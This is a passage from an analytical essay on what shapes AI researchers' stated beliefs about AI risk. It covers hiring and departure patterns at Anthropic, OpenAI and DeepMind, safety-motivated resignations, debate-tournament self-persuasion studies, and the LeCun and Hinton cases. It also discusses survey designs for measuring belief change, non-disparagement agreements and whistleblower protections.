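The last column, hires per departure, depends on how fast a company grows as well as how many people leave, so it doesn't measure loyalty. Suppose two companies each lose 10 percent of their staff in a year. One grows by 20 percent, so it hires 30 people for every 100 it had, or three for each departure. The other grows by 150 percent, so it hires 16 for each departure, even though its staff are just as likely to leave.

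Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI. If both companies grew at those rates in 2025, the ratios in the table imply that the year's departures equalled about 7 percent of Anthropic's starting staff and 21 percent of OpenAI's. Even after this correction, Anthropic seems to keep a larger share of its staff, as SignalFire also found.

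Moves between the companies favour Anthropic too. SignalFire reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and gives a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 for DeepMind. It isn't clear whether SignalFire adjusted for the companies' sizes. If it just counted people, much of the imbalance could be because the larger companies had more people who could leave.

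Neither firm recorded what anyone believed about AI risk, and the destinations suggest that many people moved for other reasons. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. If fear of AI had been the main motive, Meta should have been much less popular than Anthropic. Nolan interviewed five current and former DeepMind staff, who attributed the departures to rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

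Commercial pressure has affected who stays at DeepMind. The company tightened its rules on publishing research, including a six-month embargo on some papers, so that competitors couldn't benefit. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The researchers who left over these changes disliked secrecy or product work, which is different from fearing extinction. But if people who like open-ended research tend to be more or less worried about AI risk than their colleagues, their departure would still change the average level of worry at DeepMind.

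At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, arrivals matter far more than departures. With growth of 152 percent in a year, at least 60 percent of the research staff at the end of that year joined during it. According to an article on SignalFire's site, 95 percent of people who get a job offer from Anthropic accept it. So if its new staff are unusually worried about AI risk, most of the sorting must happen before the offer, when people decide whether to apply and Anthropic decides whom to hire.

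### Resignations over safety

Departures get more attention than arrivals, partly because people who leave explain why. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had also criticized that company.

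Coxon also wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His comparison is consistent with Anthropic's higher signature rate on the pacing letter, but it is one man's impression, and he had known one of the workforces for only four months.

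At the start of October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, argued in The Atlantic that the company relies on trial and error. He said this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures grow as the models become more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

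Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This is believable given Zeki's figures, which put workforce growth at 97 percent a year. At that rate, the workforce would become almost 11 times as large in three and a half years, so even if nobody had left, only about 9 percent of today's staff would have been there at the start.

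Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings like Coxon's from more senior people since 2023. Many of the earlier departures were from OpenAI. The best known is Jan Leike's. He led OpenAI's alignment work and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The table lists other departures for which the reasons are on record.

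| Person | Left | Reason given | Next employer or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | No longer trusted it to act responsibly when AGI was near | AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Wanted to concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Wanted more freedom to study AI policy | Independent policy work |
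| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Wants outsiders to check AI companies | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both his employers were racing towards superintelligence | Not announced |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | The company was not careful enough | Not announced |

Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth so that he could criticize the company, which is particularly strong evidence that he believed what he said. (OpenAI later dropped the policy that threatened the shares.) Other cases are less clear. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over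 its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Attributing every such departure to fear of extinction would exaggerate how many people left because of it.

Some safety researchers left because they were fired. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covers the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three more over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, shortly before Robinson's resignation became public. If worried employees are more likely to break rules to warn people, enforcing the rules will remove them faster than their colleagues, whatever the managers intend.

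### How a company can come to look calmer

The invented company has 100 worried employees and 80 others. If 40 of the worried employees resign and only eight of the others do, 60 of the remaining 132 are worried, and the worried share falls from 56 to 45 percent. Someone who compared surveys from before and after the resignations might conclude that the company had reassured its staff, even though no one had changed their mind.

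Departures change a comparison between companies more when the people who leave join a rival, as Leike and Schulman did. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are worried about AI risk. If 50 of the worried staff move from the first company to the second, the worried share falls to 26 percent at the first and rises to 33 percent at the second, a gap of seven points.

The resignations that make the news are too few to change the share of worried staff much at today's companies. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 staff were worried and 100 of those people left without being replaced, the share would drop by less than one percentage point. Departures can change a single team much more. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the about 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left within months (Fortune, 2024). Companies also refill these jobs, often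 with people who have similar concerns. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026, Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there, took over temporarily, according to Gizmodo.

Worry about AI is not enough on its own to make people leave. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed, and VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that Anthropic "is trying its best". Staff who fear AI but trust their employer have less reason to leave than those who fear AI and distrust their employer, so resignations may reduce suspicion of the company among the remaining staff more than they reduce the average estimate of the danger. Exit surveys should measure both suspicion of the company and perceived danger.

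### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants more of these people to quit. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI before China and its less responsible rivals. Bengio disagrees because he thinks neither country, and none of the companies, is ready to build such systems safely. He also doubts governments will regulate them in time.

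Bengio offers an alternative employer, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He says it lacks "time, and people like you", so he too has an interest in the advice he gives. Critics of his approach doubt it will work well enough, or soon enough, to matter.

Bengio accepts that there are "real reasons to continue" at a frontier company, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Benton says safety researchers he knows commonly give another reason, that less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped. Access matters only if an employee can use it to change what the company does. The replacement argument holds only if the next person would do the job noticeably worse, and it is weaker for someone whose work makes models more capable, because a less able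 replacement would slow the AI race.

Coxon gave a less hopeful account of why his colleagues stayed. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. A forum proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, tries to address this with a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for some months, but only if enough people at every frontier company made the same promise, so nobody would have to act alone. Names would stay secret until the condition was met, but the number of pledges from each company would be public, which would show how many people would make a personal sacrifice to slow AI down.

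The dispute matters for measurement as well as ethics, because where worried researchers choose to work could change how worried an organization's staff seem on average, even if its business model stays the same. If worried researchers follow Bengio's advice, staff at frontier companies will seem less worried and staff at places like LawZero more so. Staff at the companies will seem more worried if these researchers instead follow the older advice to work on safety from the inside.

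### Pay, computing power and visas

Many people choose an AI job for reasons unrelated to risk, most obviously pay. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally made large offers to researchers at rival companies, and OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match them but said his employees were staying anyway. Staying may have been the more profitable choice, so it doesn't prove their commitment to safety. Those who stayed kept their Anthropic shares, and by September 2026, according to Nolan, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

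Motives that affect everyone equally make a workforce more like the rest of the field. In the invented example, suppose higher pay lets the company hire another 3 percent of each group. It then employs 160 worried researchers and 320 others, and the worried share falls from 56 to 33 percent. A company that began with a few committed believers could become much more typical of the field as it grew, even if none of them left.

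Computing power attracts people too, because only a few places have enough of it to train the largest models. In January 2026, several researchers left the startup Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes that young labs may struggle to get enough chips, and that Thinking Machines had released only one product and said little about its business plans. The desire for computing power is partly related to beliefs about risk, because people who expect bigger models to keep getting smarter have the most reason to want the chips and may also have more reason to worry about the consequences.

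Visas can keep people in jobs they would otherwise leave. An employee with an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ends. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents, but for the others, resigning over safety could mean leaving the country.

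Motives unrelated to AI risk can still create a gap in beliefs between employers if they affect some groups more than others. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median probability given to extinction was higher among researchers who took their first degree in Asia than among those who took it in Europe or North America. A company that sponsors many visas might therefore have a more worried staff than a small nonprofit that sponsors none, even if neither employer asked about AI risk and no applicant considered it.

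## Whether the job changes beliefs

Selection can create a gap in beliefs between employers without anyone changing their mind. But researchers do change their minds during their careers, and an employer could contribute to this in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Route | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Staff see unreleased models or test results | Beliefs shift after access, and outsiders shift the same way once the evidence is public |
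| Agreement with colleagues | People adopt the views common in their team | Beliefs drift towards the team's average, even on questions where the employer has no stake |
| Self-protective reasoning | People favour conclusions that protect their income or self-image | Beliefs drift towards whatever suits the person, especially among those with the most to lose |
| Pressure on speech | People say what is safe to say | Anonymous answers differ from public ones, and statements change soon after people leave |

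Pressure on speech changes only what company staff say they believe. Inside information would change what they actually think and make them better judges of the danger than outsiders. Self-protective reasoning would also change what they think, but it would make them worse judges than outsiders.

Self-protective reasoning also complicates Andrew Ng's accusation that closed developers stress danger to hurt their rivals. A company might profit if the public feared AI, but an engineer there has a personal reason not to believe that her work could kill everyone. She could also protect her self-image by believing that AI is very dangerous and that her employer is the safest company to build it. A survey with questions only about the danger would miss her belief about her employer.

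Field and colleagues' interviews contain hints of several ways a workplace could affect what researchers believe or say about AI risk. Participants generally said their colleagues shared their views, which may be because colleagues influence each other or because companies hire like-minded people. One company researcher said that in an academic setting "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. If he was right, academics appear less worried about AI risk than they are.

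Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people sometimes agree only in public. Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they wrote their answers privately.

### What arguing for a side does

People may also come to believe what they argue for. This is hard to study in ordinary jobs, because people usually choose employers whose positions they can defend. Debating tournaments remove that choice by assigning sides at random.

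*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international debating tournaments, held in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 motions, on subjects such as the regulation of big technology companies. After learning the motion and their side, they had 15 minutes to prepare without research. They then filled in one survey before speaking and another after the hour-long debate.

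The surveys asked debaters how likely it was that certain statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one question asked about how many British people had told pollsters that open borders did more harm than good. Debaters also estimated how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win in other rooms, which separated their confidence in the case from their confidence in their own speaking. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chance of a cash prize. Finally, they chose one of nine ways to split money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

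| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that teams for the motion would win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
| Donations to a charity that favours the motion | 0.1 of a step (not significant) | 0.2 of a step |

Before learning their sides, the two groups of debaters gave the same average answers about the facts. After they learned their sides, a 7-point gap opened within 15 minutes. By comparison, debaters whose politics matched the motion differed from the others by 4.6 points on the same questions. Hearing the opposing arguments for an hour didn't reliably close the gap between the sides, and about 80 percent of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

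The gap on factual questions was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating experience and 10 among the others, but confidence shifted just as much in both groups. Raising the accuracy prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, which suggests that the debaters believed their answers and were not just being loyal to their side.

The 7-point gap is between people arguing for opposite sides. The online judges, who knew the motion but had no side to defend, gave answers roughly halfway between the two groups, so each side had moved about 3.5 points. If a job had the same effect, AI staff arguing for and against open release might end up 7 points apart, but either group would differ from neutral academics by only about 3.5 points, much less than the 10 to 15 points suggested by the toxicology surveys.

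Years of arguing might have a larger effect than 15 minutes of it, though the experiments can't show whether the effect accumulates. Most AI researchers spend their days training models rather than defending company policy, so self-persuasion should be strongest among executives, lobbyists and recruiters.

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that their average effect was about 21 percent of the average in laboratory studies, perhaps because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose divisive topics. One laboratory study is closer to employment because it involved pay. Participants who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The study had only 99 participants, but it shows that a financial interest can affect people's own decisions as well as their advice.

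In another group of experiments, people played opposing sides in an invented lawsuit and predicted what the judge would award. They disagreed more when they learned their side before reading the evidence than when they learned it afterward. If people form beliefs about AI risk the same way, those who studied the arguments about extinction before joining a company should change their views less than colleagues who first encountered those arguments at work. A survey could test this by asking people when they first read about the subject.

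### Yann LeCun's stable view

Yann LeCun has spoken about AI risk for more than a decade and worked for very different organizations, so his career may help show whether a job changes beliefs. In October 2013, while he was a professor at New York University, he warned that hype was dangerous to AI and had repeatedly damaged the field. He joined Facebook, now Meta, that December. The warning was about exaggerated claims of AI's abilities, so it isn't a baseline for his views on extinction.

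In May 2014, Yann LeCun told Reddit users that researchers were "very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence, but said the problem should be taken "very seriously". In a 2016 question-and-answer session, he said people "would have to be very stupid" to let AI become such a threat (City A.M., *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reports him saying that human-level AI was still decades off.

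LeCun's language later became harsher. He called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*) and "complete B.S." in 2024 (TechSpot). Meta had begun publishing the weights of its Llama models by then, so the harsher tone suited its business. But extinction warnings also became front-page news in 2023, and LeCun had many more people to disagree with.

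LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. Within a month he was seeking investment in a new company, AMI Labs, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). If Meta had been holding down his estimate of the danger, that estimate should have risen after he left.

LeCun's view looks stable, but his new business also benefits from it. AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, is developing systems that learn how the physical world works as an alternative to large language models, so it would have better prospects if language models were a dead end. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he advises people to ignore AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, but he has an interest in making those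 products seem limited.

Still, LeCun's belief probably came before his business. He published a plan for a different kind of AI in 2022, when Meta was investing heavily in language models, so his technical views conflicted with his employer's strategy. His safety argument against language models is less consistent. In the podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he explains why he considers them intrinsically unsafe, a claim that helps him sell an alternative. But in Seoul that October, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said developers could adjust them to avoid dangerous answers, which helps him argue against slowing AI development.

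### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind while working for Google. In 2015, two years after he joined the company, he told The New Yorker that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He was gloomy about how governments would use it, so he was never an optimist like LeCun. By 2023 he thought human-level AI might be much closer, and in December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent.

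While still at Google, Geoffrey Hinton told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The interview was broadcast about five weeks before his departure became public. According to Digital Trends, he left in May 2023 so that he could share his thoughts more freely. That reason suggests that his job limited what he said, but he had already mentioned the danger publicly, and leaving let him campaign about it.

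Inside information is a better explanation for Hinton's change of mind. He said the abilities of recent language models had surprised him, and one of his examples was a Google model that could explain jokes, which few outsiders had been able to try. However, millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, and some professors who had never worked for an AI company became alarmed at about the same time. Working at Google may have let him see the evidence a little earlier, but he might have changed his mind even if he had worked elsewhere.

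His case counts against self-protective reasoning, since someone defending his salary or his life's work should have become less worried about AI. But he was 75 when he left, with a secure reputation, and had less to lose than a young engineer with a mortgage.

### Three less famous researchers

The statements below come from the researchers' own posts, interviews and lectures.

| Person | Date | Position then | Statement |
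|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | August 2019 | OpenAI | Failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit | 22% chance of an AI takeover |
| Paul Christiano | Autumn 2026 | OpenAI Foundation board | About 50% chance of a takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Jan Leike | December 2022 | OpenAI | Optimistic about OpenAI's approach to alignment |
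| Jan Leike | July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence could lead to human extinction |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Leaving OpenAI | Building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | AI safety nonprofit | A detailed scenario of rapid AI progress up to 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2024 | Recently left OpenAI | 50% chance of AGI by 2027, 70% chance of catastrophe |

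Christiano's numbers rise from 10 to 50 percent, but they measure different things, and the last applies only if developers don't slow down. Still, he continued to give alarming estimates in public after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

Leike's view of AI risk looks stable. He warned of extinction while he worked at OpenAI and called the work inherently dangerous when he left. His statements about OpenAI changed from optimistic to critical. He may have lost trust in the company over those months, or distrusted it earlier and felt unable to say so.

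Whether Kokotajlo's beliefs seem to have changed at OpenAI depends heavily on which of his earlier statements is the starting point. His 2021 scenario, published the year before he joined, already described very fast progress. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he had once predicted AGI for about 2050 and had shortened his forecast after seeing how quickly AI was improving, which on its own would suggest that he formed this belief at OpenAI.

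LeCun and Leike therefore show fairly stable views of the danger, Hinton's case fits the explanation that inside information changes beliefs, and the other two people's statements over time are too inconsistent to classify. None of the five clearly adopted a belief that was convenient for their employer. This is weak evidence against employers influencing beliefs, because people become known for their views on AI risk by being unusually outspoken, and outspoken people may be the hardest to influence.

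An author can also pick cases to suit almost any conclusion. Suppose 1,000 researchers change employers, and over the next few years 100 become more worried, 100 become less worried and 800 stay the same, all for reasons unrelated to their jobs. An author could still truthfully describe 100 people whose new employer seemed to make them more worried, or 100 whose new employer seemed to make them less worried.

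### When a company changes its strategy

A change of strategy is a better test because it affects everyone at a company, including people who never speak in public. Two candidates are OpenAI's return to publishing weights in August 2025 and Meta's launch of a closed flagship model in April 2026.

Suppose that a firm stops releasing weights, and the share of its researchers who worry about catastrophe rises from 20 to 35 percent. The new policy may have had nothing to do with it, because frightening news could have raised worry everywhere. A second firm that kept its policy shows what might have happened anyway. Worry there rose from 22 to 30 percent over the same period:

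*(35 − 20) − (30 − 22) = 15 − 8 = 7 points*

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It attributes eight points of the rise at the first firm to whatever affected both firms, which leaves seven points to explain. The estimate assumes that worry would have risen equally at both firms without the policy change, though the firms don't need to start at the same level.

That assumption could easily fail. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, may have alarmed OpenAI's staff more than other companies' staff. An analyst who used OpenAI as the comparison for Meta would then subtract too much. The policy change could also result from growing worry, if a company's leaders and researchers both saw a disturbing test result and the leaders stopped releasing weights because of it. At least two surveys before the change would help by showing whether worry was already rising faster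 at that firm.

A firm that starts publishing weights provides a check in the opposite direction. If release policy influences beliefs, the firm's researchers should come to see publication as less dangerous, compared with researchers elsewhere. Bad news that raised worry everywhere could not by itself produce that pattern.

### Following the same people

Even a perfect comparison firm wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind because of the new policy. Suppose each firm has 100 researchers. Nobody leaves the firm that kept its policy, but at the other firm 25 people leave and 25 join:

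| Researchers at the firm that stopped releasing weights | Number | Worried before | Worried after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 75 | 17 | 23 |
| Left | 25 | 3 | Not surveyed |
| Joined | 25 | Not surveyed | 12 |
| All staff at the time | 100 | 20 | 35 |

Among the people who stayed, the worried share rose from 22.7 to 30.7 percent, the same eight-point increase as at the other firm. The other seven points of the firm's 15-point rise came from turnover, perhaps because supporters of open release resigned and the firm hired people used to working on closed models. Two anonymous surveys would have produced the same totals, 20 and 35 percent, if all 100 people had stayed and 15 had become worried.

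This is a realistic problem at Meta, which recruited many researchers from closed developers in the year before its own policy changed.

Surveying only the people who stayed can also mislead. If a new policy persuades half the staff and the other half resign because they disagree with it, everyone who remains will agree with it, and the policy will seem to have persuaded everyone. Researchers therefore need to follow everyone who worked at the firm before the change, including those who leave. In the earlier example, if five of the 25 leavers were worried by the time of the second survey, 28 of the original 100 would be worried, again a rise of eight points.

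Surveying the same people twice also reduces the number of people needed. With a new random sample each time, a study would need about 1,230 people from each firm in each survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-point difference. With the same people, it would need about 500 from each firm if their answers were fairly consistent (a correlation of 0.6). Few AI companies employ that many researchers, so a study would probably have to combine several firms that changed policy at different times.

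Real data of this kind are scarce. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues resurveyed some people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey in 2016. As a group, they moved their forecast for when machines could outperform people at every task from 2062 to 2076, but so few took part that the change could be due to chance. The forecast was about the pace of AI, not its danger, and the published result doesn't separate people who had changed employers. The questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are also mostly about progress.

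Field and colleagues describe their interviews as a snapshot. Interviewing the same 25 people again would be cheap, and some have probably changed jobs since 2025. The group is too small to measure the average effect of changing jobs, but new interviews could show whether those who moved attribute their current views to what they saw, whom they worked with, or feeling able to say things they previously felt they couldn't.

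### What staff are free to say

A researcher's silence can look like a lack of worry. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

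After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told most former employees that it no longer bound them.

People who left OpenAI before May 2024 and didn't criticize it may have been content, or they may have signed its non-disparagement agreement. If people who had left years earlier became more critical once OpenAI released them from it, that would be good evidence that the agreement had kept them quiet, since their jobs hadn't changed. The agreement covered criticism of the company, not opinions about AI in general, but it is hard to explain why a former employer's work might cause a catastrophe without criticizing the employer.

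In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Hill, they asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

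In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which raised the question of retaliation again. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job.

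*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds Wang's account that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch, Turner and Scorah campaign for or assist whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to judge. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage colleagues from speaking, because colleagues don't know exactly what could get them dismissed. The three researchers said they feared this had already begun. If OpenAI staff express less worry in surveys after October 2026, it may be because they are more cautious about speaking.

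A survey can measure such caution by giving people deniability. Each person is asked whether they are worried and privately tosses a coin, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a single "yes" means, but the survey still shows roughly how many people in the group are worried. If 60 percent answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of the group are worried. If only 12 percent admit to worry when asked directly, about 8 percent of the group are worried but feel pressure not to say so.

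Legal protection for staff who report dangers is still uneven. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as one involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains models may not be covered, so safety staff have more legal freedom to report dangers than many of their colleagues.

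Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more AI workers and protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. Both proposals were still before Congress that August.

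These measures protect people who report a danger through particular channels, such as a regulator or a manager. They would do little for an employee who tells a journalist that she puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, because she is giving an opinion about the future rather than reporting a specific danger.
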